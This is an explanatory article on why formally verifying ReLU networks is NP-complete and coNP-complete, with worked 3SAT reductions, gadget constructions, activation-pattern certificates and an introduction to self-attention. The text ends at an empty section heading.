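# Why verifying neural networks is NP-hard, and what self-attention adds to the difficulty

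## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what would make that hard?

Verifying a neural network means proving that a trained network's output meets a given condition for every input in an allowed set. The approach comes from formal methods, which computer scientists first developed for ordinary programs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, gives the usual motive, which is that cars and medical systems now contain networks whose structure is opaque and in which small changes to an input can have large effects. For the most common kind of network, the problem is NP-complete. The attention layers inside transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add other difficulties.

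### Layers, weights and ReLU

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, the biases, and applies an activation function f:

y = f(Ax + b)

The result y becomes the input to the next layer, and the last layer's result is the network's output. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies f to the total. If f returned its input unchanged, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had.

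The most important activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink, so it is piecewise linear, and so is any network that uses only ReLUs and weighted sums.

Bollig has an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

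h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For the input (3, 5), the three sums are −2, 5 and −5, the ReLUs turn them into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (3, −4), the sums are 7, −4 and 4, the ReLUs give 7, 0 and 4, and the output is 7 + 0 − 4 = 3. The network returns the larger input both times, and it always will, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂, and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs and is already a very small verification.

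Bollig then keeps the same three ReLUs and changes the weights to less tidy numbers, closer to what training produces:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

This network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93), each close to the maximum of the two inputs. These three tests don't reveal that it fails on (−5, −5), where it returns 0.07 instead of −5. None of the three sums is positive for that input, so every ReLU gives zero and only the final bias is left.

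### The reachability question

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, state the problem in the form that most complexity results use. The input has three parts:

- a network N with piecewise linear activation functions and rational weights;
- an input condition, which is a list of linear inequalities such as c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ ≤ b that must all hold together;
- an output condition of the same form, on the outputs of N.

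The reachability question is whether some vector x of real numbers satisfies the input condition while N(x) satisfies the output condition. In verification, the output condition usually describes unwanted outputs, so the hoped-for answer is "no".

We can ask whether any pair of inputs between −5 and −1 makes the untidy network above output zero or more. The answer is yes, and (−5, −5) is a witness. A network that correctly computed the maximum would output a negative number for every such pair.

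The property researchers study most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the network's decision. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines this for a classifier that gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The definition uses a ball around one example x₀, containing all inputs x whose distance from x₀ is at most some small ε. The classifier is robust there if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball.

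This is a case of reachability, at least when distance means the largest change in any single coordinate. Suppose the input is a grey-scale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28. "Every pixel stays within ε of its original value" is then 2 × 784 = 1,568 linear inequalities. If the image shows a 7, the bad outcome "the score for 1 is at least the score for 7" is one more linear inequality, on the outputs. Nine such questions, one for each wrong digit, settle the matter, and the classifier is robust around this image exactly when all nine answers are "no". (With the ordinary Euclidean distance the ball is round, and linear inequalities can only approximate it.)

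Other properties can be written in the same form with a little work. Bollig mentions fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision, and the equivalence of a large network and a smaller one meant to replace it. Each property compares two runs, so we treat two networks side by side as a single larger network and ask whether their decisions can differ. Nobody can write "the picture shows a dog" as a list of inequalities, and Bollig remarks that if we could define that precisely, we would probably not need the network. Verification therefore proves something narrower than "the classifier is right", and a network can be provably robust around an image that it misclassifies.

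Testing can't replace verification because it only runs the network on chosen inputs. A single failure is conclusive, but a thousand successes leave all other inputs unchecked. Sälzer and Lange point out that neither testing nor adversarial attacks, which search cleverly for failures, can guarantee that there are none. Testing a fine grid of inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Trying just three values for each of 784 pixels takes 3⁷⁸⁴ runs, roughly 10³⁷⁴, and would still leave the values in between unchecked.

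A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe network, and complete if it always reaches the right answer, whether that is "safe" or "unsafe". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Useful tools that are sound but incomplete can prove some safe networks safe, but not all. For example, the method of Shi and colleagues computes a number guaranteed to be at or below the true worst-case margin between the correct class and its rival. If that number is positive, the network is robust in the ball. If it is negative, the network may be fragile or the estimate may be too pessimistic, and the result doesn't show which. The hardness results concern the exact question, which a sound and complete verifier has to answer.

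### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. For reachability, the length is the space needed to write out the network and both conditions. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time on the worst input of length n is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. Exponential functions eventually grow much faster than any such power. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Linear programming, which asks whether a list of linear inequalities over real numbers has a solution, is in P.

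NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked fast. Every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and no certificate can make a false "yes" pass. The standard example is 3SAT. Its input is a set of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. For instance:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

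The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Here, setting a and c to true and b and d to false works, which takes a few seconds to check. Finding such a choice can take far longer. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but none is known to run in polynomial time on every formula.

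A reduction is a fast translation from one problem into another that preserves the answer. To reduce 3SAT to a problem B is to give a polynomial-time recipe that turns any formula into an instance of B whose answer is "yes" exactly when the formula has a satisfying choice. Any fast algorithm for B would then solve 3SAT as well, so B is at least as hard. (The direction is easy to get backwards: one translates *from* the problem already known to be hard.)

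A simple reduction turns a 3SAT formula into linear inequalities. Each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause becomes an inequality. For example, "a or b or not c" becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when all the inequalities have a common solution in zeros and ones, so solving linear inequalities over zeros and ones is at least as hard as 3SAT. The hardness comes from the restriction to zeros and ones. If the variables can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the problem is in P, but the reduction no longer works, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies every inequality even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

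A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3SAT is NP-complete. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that tens of thousands of other problems are too. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

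Verifying that a network is safe means showing that the answer to the reachability question is "no", so the relevant class is coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. If the question is "is this network safe?", a single bad input is a certificate for "no", provided it can be written down briefly, because anyone can check it by running the network. No known kind of certificate for "safe" is always short. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, then no coNP-complete problem has short certificates for all its "yes" answers, and some safe networks will have only long proofs of safety, whatever form of proof one chooses.

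NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on *every* instance, but a particular instance, or a family of instances that engineers care about, may still be tractable. The travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through given places exists within a given length, is NP-complete, yet very large instances can sometimes be solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one with 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a very good tour in March 2003, and in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on a single machine, researchers proved that no shorter one exists. The proof came fourteen months after the tour, and a verifier that certifies a network as safe also has to prove that something does not exist.

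Hardness also rests on the assumption that P and NP are different. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c > 0. The new algorithm beats that bound but is still far slower than polynomial. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it brings nothing new for problems such as travelling salesman, because translating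 them into 3SAT creates too many variables. A faster 3SAT algorithm therefore does not automatically give a faster verifier. The new algorithm does not speed up 3SAT in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The refutation affects any hardness result that assumes the hypothesis, but NP-hardness does not depend on it.

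Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing with additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, having put it at 97% before the October result and 95% after it. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off, but Fortnow, on Computational Complexity on 3 December, did not expect to see one in his lifetime. Fortnow also points out that a proof either way might not settle what is practical, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from it while solvers still handle the problems people actually have.

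Some problems are harder than any in NP. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and it includes all of NEXPTIME. The hardest problems in either class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The best-known example is deciding whether a given program ever stops.

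### One attention head

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ, one for each position. In a text, a position holds roughly a word. Some layers process each position separately, in the feed-forward way described above. The self-attention layers combine information from different positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel.

A head has three weight matrices, Q, K and V. From the vector at each position i it computes a query, a key and a value:

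qᵢ = Qxᵢ, kᵢ = Kxᵢ, vᵢ = Vxᵢ

For each pair of positions it then computes a score. This is the scalar product of the query at i with the key at j (multiply matching entries and add up the results), divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

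wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

For example, if two positions have scores of 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 2.718 and 1, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 and the output is about 0.73v₁ + 0.27v₂.

The definition of robustness needs one change for transformers. Shi and colleagues, who built the first robustness verifier for them, let the vector at each of certain positions in a sentence move within a ball of radius ε and hold the other vectors fixed. For a classifier that labels a film review positive or negative, the question is whether any such movement can flip the label.

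## Why is verifying a ReLU network NP-complete?

The claim that the reachability question is NP-complete has two parts, NP-hardness and membership in NP. The problem is NP-hard because a polynomial-time translation turns every 3SAT formula into a ReLU network and a pair of conditions, such that the network can reach the specified output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It is in NP because every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for both parts in the appendix to *Reluplex*, a paper on a verification tool. Their result is correct, but each part of the argument has a gap, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. Both gaps occur where the network's real-valued inputs have to stand in for something finite.

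### Building a network from a formula

The translation assembles the network from small pieces called gadgets, which imitate logical operations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first three are:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

and(y₁, …, yₘ) = y₁ + … + yₘ

The not gadget swaps 0 and 1. In the or gadget, if all three inputs are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and returns 0, so the gadget outputs 1. The and gadget only adds its m inputs, so if each is 0 or 1, the total is m exactly when all of them are 1.

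Sälzer and Lange use this formula as their example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has one input for each variable and one or gadget for each clause, with a not gadget in front wherever the clause negates a variable. An and gadget adds up the results:

y = or(x₀, x₁, x₂) + or(1 − x₀, x₁, 1 − x₂) + or(1 − x₁, x₂, x₃)

The output condition is y = 3, which is short for the two inequalities y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 3.

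The input (0, 1, 1, 0) makes X₁ and X₂ true and the other two variables false. The literals of the first clause then have the values 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and returns 0, so the clause outputs 1. The literals of the second clause have the values 1, 1 and 0, which also add up to 2, so it outputs 1 as well. Those of the third have the values 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The ReLU receives 1 − 1 = 0 and returns 0, so this clause also outputs 1. The three outputs add up to y = 3, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

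For (1, 0, 1, 0), the first clause has the values 1, 0 and 1 and outputs 1. The second clause has the values 0, 0 and 0, because X₀ and X₂ are true and the clause negates both. Its ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the clause outputs 0. The third clause has the values 1, 1 and 0 and outputs 1. Therefore y = 2, and the output condition fails, as it should, because the assignment doesn't satisfy the second clause.

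The second input also shows why the network needs ReLUs. Without them we would just add up the literals, and the clause totals of 2, 0 and 2 would sum to 4, which is more than 3 even though one clause is false. The ReLU caps each clause at 1, so a clause with two true literals can't make up for a clause with none. Of the sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones, ten satisfy the formula and give 3, and the other six each leave one clause false and give 2.

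### Inputs between 0 and 1

The hardness proof is not yet complete, because the reachability question allows any real inputs that meet the input condition, not only zeros and ones. If all four inputs are ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not, so the literals in each clause sum to 1½. Each ReLU then receives −½ and returns 0, each clause outputs 1, and y = 3.

Nothing in that calculation depended on the formula. Consider an unsatisfiable one, with three variables a, b and c and all eight clauses that one can form by negating some, all or none of them:

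(a or b or c) and (a or b or not c) and … and (not a or not b or not c)

Every choice of truth values makes exactly one of these clauses false, so zeros and ones always give y = 7, but the input (½, ½, ½) gives y = 8. A network built this way would reach its target output for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the translation would be useless. Removing the value ½ would not help, because whenever all inputs lie between ⅓ and ⅔, every literal is at least ⅓, every clause totals at least 1, and the condition holds.

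The same thing went wrong with linear inequalities over real numbers, where setting every variable to ½ satisfied everything. An input condition can't fix it, because a list of linear inequalities that holds for x = 0 and for x = 1 also holds for every number in between. A ReLU has a kink, though, and two kinks are enough. Sälzer and Lange's fourth gadget is

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

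For any x, at most one of the two ReLUs is positive, and their sum is the distance between x and ½. That distance is ½ only when x is 0 or 1. So bool(x) is 0 for those two values and nonzero for every other real number. For example, bool(½) is −½, bool(0.2) is −0.2, and bool(3) is 2.

We now attach a bool gadget to each input and make its result an extra output of the network. For the four-variable example the outputs are y, z₀, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the output condition becomes

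y = 3 and z₀ = 0 and z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0

The input (½, ½, ½, ½) still gives y = 3, but it also gives z₀ = −½, so it fails. The bool gadgets also exclude numbers outside [0, 1], so no input condition is necessary.

To prove hardness, suppose a formula with n variables and m clauses has a satisfying assignment. If we feed that assignment to the network as zeros and ones, every bool gadget returns 0, every clause outputs 1, and y = m. Conversely, suppose some input meets the output condition. The bool gadgets force every coordinate to be 0 or 1, so each clause outputs 0 or 1. The m clause outputs add up to m, so all of them are 1 and every clause contains a true literal. The input is therefore a satisfying assignment.

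The translation is also fast. It uses two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause, so a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. The example needs 11, and a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses needs 6,000. The reachability question is therefore NP-hard.

One might object that this is an odd sort of network, because some of its units apply a ReLU and others just pass on a weighted sum. Sälzer and Lange remove the oddity with the identity

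s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

For s = −2 the right-hand side is 0 − 2. Two ReLUs can thus replace any unit that passes on its sum, at the cost of a somewhat wider layer, and the problem stays NP-hard for networks that use ReLU throughout. (It also stays hard for networks with one hidden layer or only a few distinct weights.)

### The faulty gadget

The not, or and and gadgets come from Katz and colleagues, who also saw that the inputs needed a guard against values in the middle. Their guard does not insist on exact zeros and ones. It uses a small number ε and computes

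ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x between 0 and 1, and the output condition requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They asserted that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or within ε of 1.

Sälzer and Lange tested the assertion on x = 2ε. If ε = 0.1, then x = 0.2, and the two ReLUs receive 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Both return 0, which the condition permits even though 0.2 is not within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The same happens for every x from 0.1 to 0.9. Closer to 0 or 1 the result rises, but only to 0.1, which is also permitted. For any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the condition does not exclude the input with ½ everywhere, and the translation again gives "yes" for unsatisfiable formulas.

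Katz and colleagues later mended the gadget themselves, as Sälzer and Lange note. The formula can stay if the condition asks for a result between ε/2 and ε. The middle values, which give 0, then fail, and only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1 remain. Because these inputs are not exact, the clause outputs are not exact either, and we have to check that the errors can't add up to a false "yes". A clause with a true literal outputs at least 1 − ε/2. A clause without one has three literals of at most ε/2 each, so it outputs at most 3ε/2. If we require y ≥ m(1 − ε/2), a single false clause keeps y below the threshold as long as

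(m − 1) + 3ε/2 < m(1 − ε/2), which means ε < 2/(m + 3)

With three clauses and ε = 0.1, satisfying inputs give at least 2.85 and all others give at most 2.15. This repair works, but ε has to shrink as the formula grows. The bool gadget removes the need to adjust ε because it accepts only exact zeros and ones.

Sälzer and Lange found a related mistake in a 2018 hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which uses the sign function to turn real numbers into truth values. The sign function treats −3 and −1 alike, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs. A proof that treats every negative number as "false" and then keeps adding will therefore admit real inputs that match no satisfying assignment. Sälzer and Lange never doubted the theorem itself. In all these cases the difficulty was making a continuous input behave like a discrete one, a step that is easy to get wrong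 when argued informally.

### A short certificate for "yes"

Katz and colleagues proposed the obvious certificate for a "yes" answer, the network input itself. A certificate's length must be at most polynomial in the length of the question, but their argument gives no bound on it. A real number can have infinitely many digits. Even if the input contains only fractions, their numerators and denominators might need exponentially many digits, and reading the certificate would then take too long.

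For other kinds of function, witnesses can become very long. If we start with 2 and square k times, we get 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which has more than 2ᵏ binary digits. After a hundred squarings, the number would be too long for anyone to write down. A ReLU network multiplies its unknown values only by fixed weights, so it can't square them. This suggests that its witnesses stay short, which is true but needs a proof.

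*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, the first version of Sälzer and Lange's (2021) paper, repairs the proof by changing the certificate from the input to a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. This list is called the activation pattern, and it is k bits long for a network with k ReLUs.

Let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and h the value that comes out. The equation h = ReLU(s) is not linear, but it is a choice between two linear descriptions:

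- on: s ≥ 0 and h = s
- off: s ≤ 0 and h = 0

(At s = 0 both descriptions apply and give h = 0, so the overlap is harmless.) Once the certificate specifies which description to use for each ReLU, all the constraints are linear. The input and output conditions are already linear inequalities, and each unit's sum is a linear expression in the previous layer's values. With the inputs and all the values inside the network as unknowns, these constraints form a linear program, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

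We can try this on the untidy three-ReLU network that was supposed to compute a maximum. The question was whether two inputs between −5 and −1 can make its output zero or more. As a certificate, take the pattern "off, off, off". It produces the linear program

−5 ≤ x₁ ≤ −1 and −5 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1

0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≤ 0

−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ ≤ 0

1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ ≤ 0

y = 0.07 and y ≥ 0

The old witness (−5, −5) and the point (−5, −3) are both solutions. The checker doesn't need either one in advance, because solving the program produces a solution.

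The general proof works the same way. If the answer to the reachability question is "yes", some input x produces an output that meets the condition. Running the network on x shows which ReLUs have a sum of zero or more. This is the pattern, and x together with the values inside the network solves the linear program for that pattern. Conversely, any solution to the linear program for any pattern satisfies all the ReLU equations, so its input coordinates produce an output that meets the condition. A wrong pattern can therefore lead to a program without solutions, but never to a false "yes". This proves that the reachability question is in NP.

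This argument also supplies the bound that Katz and colleagues lacked. A standard theorem says that if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This is because some solution lies at a corner, where enough of the inequalities hold as equalities to fix all the values (after we set any unknown that remains free to zero). Solving those equations gives fractions whose numerators and denominators are determinants of the coefficients, and for n equations with b-bit whole numbers as coefficients, a determinant has at most about n(b + log₂ n) bits. So if a suitable input exists, one of polynomial length exists, and the original certificate works. The proof in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses this corrected version of the certificate, guessing a rational input of polynomial length and evaluating the network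 exactly.

Sälzer and Lange's longer version extends the argument to every piecewise linear activation function. The certificate records which piece of the function each unit uses. Such a function may jump at the border between two pieces, so we may need to require that a sum is strictly below the border, but linear programs only allow "at most". We therefore add a variable that measures the gap between the sum and the border, maximize that gap with the linear program, and accept the pattern only if the maximum is greater than zero.

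The problem also stays in NP if we allow more complex conditions. If the output condition can contain "or", the nine separate questions for the handwritten 7 become a single question of whether the score for any wrong digit can reach the score for 7. The certificate then includes that digit along with the activation pattern. We can also allow negation, because "not (x ≤ 2)" is the strict inequality x > 2.

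The two halves of the proof are closely connected. In the network built from a formula, each variable x has a bool gadget with two ReLUs. When x is 0, the first is on and the second is off, and when x is 1, the reverse is true. An activation pattern that leads to a solution therefore gives the value of each variable in a satisfying assignment, so searching through a network's on-off states is like searching through a formula's truth values.

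The restriction to zeros and ones, which made linear inequalities hard, comes back here in another guise. Sälzer and Lange show how to write a ReLU with a switch variable t that may only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M. The sum s becomes a difference of two numbers that are not negative:

s = h − r, with 0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 − t) and 0 ≤ r ≤ Mt

For t = 0 this forces r = 0 and h = s, so the ReLU is on, and for t = 1 it forces h = 0 and s = −r, so the ReLU is off. Each ReLU adds one binary variable to an otherwise easy linear problem. The encoding works only if M is at least as large as |s| for every value s can take, and such an M is certain to exist only when the input condition bounds every input. The proof through activation patterns doesn't need bounded inputs.

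### How many linear programs?

Certificates belong to the definition of NP, but a real verifier has nobody to supply them. It can still try all the patterns. A network with k ReLUs has 2ᵏ of them, each gives one linear program, and the answer to the reachability question is "yes" exactly when at least one of the programs has a solution. This gives an algorithm that is both sound and complete:

running time ≤ 2ᵏ × (a polynomial in the length of the question)

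So if k stays below some fixed number, the problem is in P, however many inputs the network has and however long its weights are. Ten ReLUs, for example, require at most 1,024 linear programs. The problem also stays in P if the number of ReLUs grows like log₂ L, where L is the length of the question, since 2 to the power log₂ L is L. At k = 0 the network contains only weighted sums, and one linear program is enough. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the hardness comes from the ReLUs and not from the infinitely many possible inputs.

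But 2ᵏ grows quickly. Twenty ReLUs give about a million patterns, and the 300 ReLUs in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their tool give roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. However, the tool had to branch on far fewer than 300 ReLUs.

Many on/off patterns can't occur for any input, and an algorithm can skip them. In a layer of 100 ReLUs with two inputs, each ReLU switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. The pattern doesn't change within a region, so there are at most 5,051 linear programs to solve instead of 2¹⁰⁰. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to an algorithm for deeper networks. The algorithm lists the regions of the first layer, works out the linear function that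 the network computes on each, and uses the next layer's ReLUs to cut each region further, repeating this for every hidden layer. Then it solves one linear program for each region and each inequality in the output condition. For d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the running time is about n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, times a polynomial.

That is polynomial for any fixed number of inputs and layers. It is a great improvement for two inputs, but no help for the 784 pixels of a small image. A hundred ReLUs in one layer can then divide the input space into all 2¹⁰⁰ regions, because there are more inputs than ReLUs and each ReLU can switch independently of the others. It doesn't help with the networks built from 3SAT formulas either, because they have one input per variable, so the number of inputs grows with the formula.

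NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out an algorithm much faster than enumeration, because many running times lie between polynomial time and 2ᵏ. Sharper lower bounds have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. Assuming the hypothesis, Froese and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the regions essentially the best method. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses the same assumption to show that even estimating a network's robustness to within a factor of about ln n, for n hidden units, takes time exponential in some fixed power of n. Both bounds may still be true, but they now need another proof, and until someone finds one, a substantially faster algorithm than enumeration remains possible.

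### Why proving safety is coNP-complete

Verification and reachability have opposite answers on every network. A problem is coNP-complete exactly when its complement is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete because reachability is NP-complete.

The network built from a formula is safe, meaning that no input produces an output that satisfies the output condition, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Certifying the network therefore amounts to proving that none of the 2ⁿ assignments of its n variables satisfies the formula.

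Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether some input meets a linear condition on the output is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input meets it is coNP-complete, even for networks much narrower than the ones above. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) derives the coNP-hardness of verification from a different problem, deciding whether a network can output every real number, which is a special case of verification. According to Sälzer and Lange, the complexity is less clear for properties that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every input of one kind there is an input of another kind that gives the same output". They leave open how hard these properties become to verify as the two alternate more often.

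The two classes differ in the evidence a verifier can provide. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but to prove that a network is safe, the verifier has to produce a proof tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this tree as a record of how the verifier divided the problem into cases and why each case is impossible.

The untidy network gives a tree small enough to write out. The question is whether the output can be zero or less when both inputs are between −5 and −1, as it would be if the network really computed the maximum. The tree first splits on whether the first ReLU is on. If it is, then 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ 0. But both inputs are at most −1, so this sum is at most −0.53, and the case is impossible. If the first ReLU is off, the tree splits on the second. If that one is on, then −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ ≥ 0, but the sum is at most 0.5 − 1.13 =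 −0.63, so this case is impossible too. If both are off, the output is 0.97h₃ + 0.07. Since h₃ is never negative, the output is at least 0.07, so it can't be zero or less in this case either.

The three leaves of this tree cover all eight activation patterns and prove that the answer is "no" for infinitely many inputs. They also prove that the network is wrong about every pair of numbers in the square, not just (−5, −5). Leaves like these always have short proofs. If linear inequalities have no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −0.53. The multipliers are the proof for that leaf, since anyone can use them to check the arithmetic.

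So a proof can be excessively long only if its tree has too many leaves. In this example, the first split ruled out four patterns at once because the input condition already determined the state of the first ReLU. When the input condition leaves most ReLUs free to switch, the tree may need more splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of the verifier Marabou's proof trees depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing a full proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Better splitting can shrink many of these trees, but not all of them if NP and coNP differ.

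## How small or simple can a network be and still be hard to verify?

If NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have only long proofs of safety. Those networks might all be so large or contrived that nobody would build them, and then a limit on depth, width or weights would keep them out. Researchers have tried such limits one after another, and the problem has stayed NP-complete under nearly all of them. (Membership in NP carries over automatically, because a reachability question about a restricted network is still a reachability question. Only the hardness needs a new proof each time.)

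### One hidden layer and one output

For a network without hidden layers, solving one linear program settles the reachability question. One hidden layer is enough to make the question NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single output, even if both conditions are what they call simple, meaning that each inequality concerns only one variable.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

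y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (p₁ + … + pₘ)

Each distance |xᵢ − ½| is the sum of two ReLUs, as in the bool gadget. Each p is a penalty for one clause:

p = ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three literals)

A negated variable counts as 1 − xᵢ. The hidden layer has 2n + m ReLUs. The input condition keeps every xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output condition is y = n/2.

Within those bounds no distance can exceed ½, so the n distances add up to at most n/2, and the penalties can only lower the result. The output can equal n/2 only if every distance is ½ and every penalty is 0. Each input is then 0 or 1 because the distances are ½, and each clause has a true literal because the penalties are 0, so the inputs form a satisfying assignment.

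In the earlier example with four variables and three clauses, the target is 2. The satisfying input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 2 − 0 = 2. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) leaves the second clause false and gives 2 − 1 = 1. The input with ½ everywhere, which made the first version of the hardness proof fail, has no penalty, but its distance is also 0, so it gives 0. The inputs must be bounded because x = 3 has distance 2.5 and could make up for a false clause.

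The same network shows that robustness is hard too. The input condition describes the ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), if distance means the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class the constant score n/2 and the other class the score y. It classifies the centre correctly, since y = 0 there, and it is robust in the ball exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (Rescaling the inputs makes the ball as small as we like.)

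Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that verifying this kind of robustness is coNP-complete for ReLU networks in general. The same holds for checking that the output moves by at most δ near an example, and for checking that two networks compute the same function. One of Wurm's reductions handles the value ½ differently. It clips each input to the range from 0 to 1 and computes 2·ReLU(x − ½) for the variable and 2·ReLU(½ − x) for its negation. At least one of the two is always 0, and both are 0 at x = ½, so an undecided variable makes no clause true. The network adds up the literals in each clause, caps each total at 1, and sums the results over the m clauses. This sum can reach m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise. Setting every input to ½ gives 0, so deciding whether two outputs can differ by more than m − ½ also decides 3SAT.

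Some narrower questions become easy with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a network outputs zero for every input, and whether the function it computes is convex. Convexity is easy to check because the function bends only along flat surfaces, at most one for each ReLU, and is convex exactly when it bends upwards across every one of them. The algorithm can check each surface separately. With two hidden layers, both questions are hard. Deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, no biases and no condition on the input.

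### Three weights, two connections

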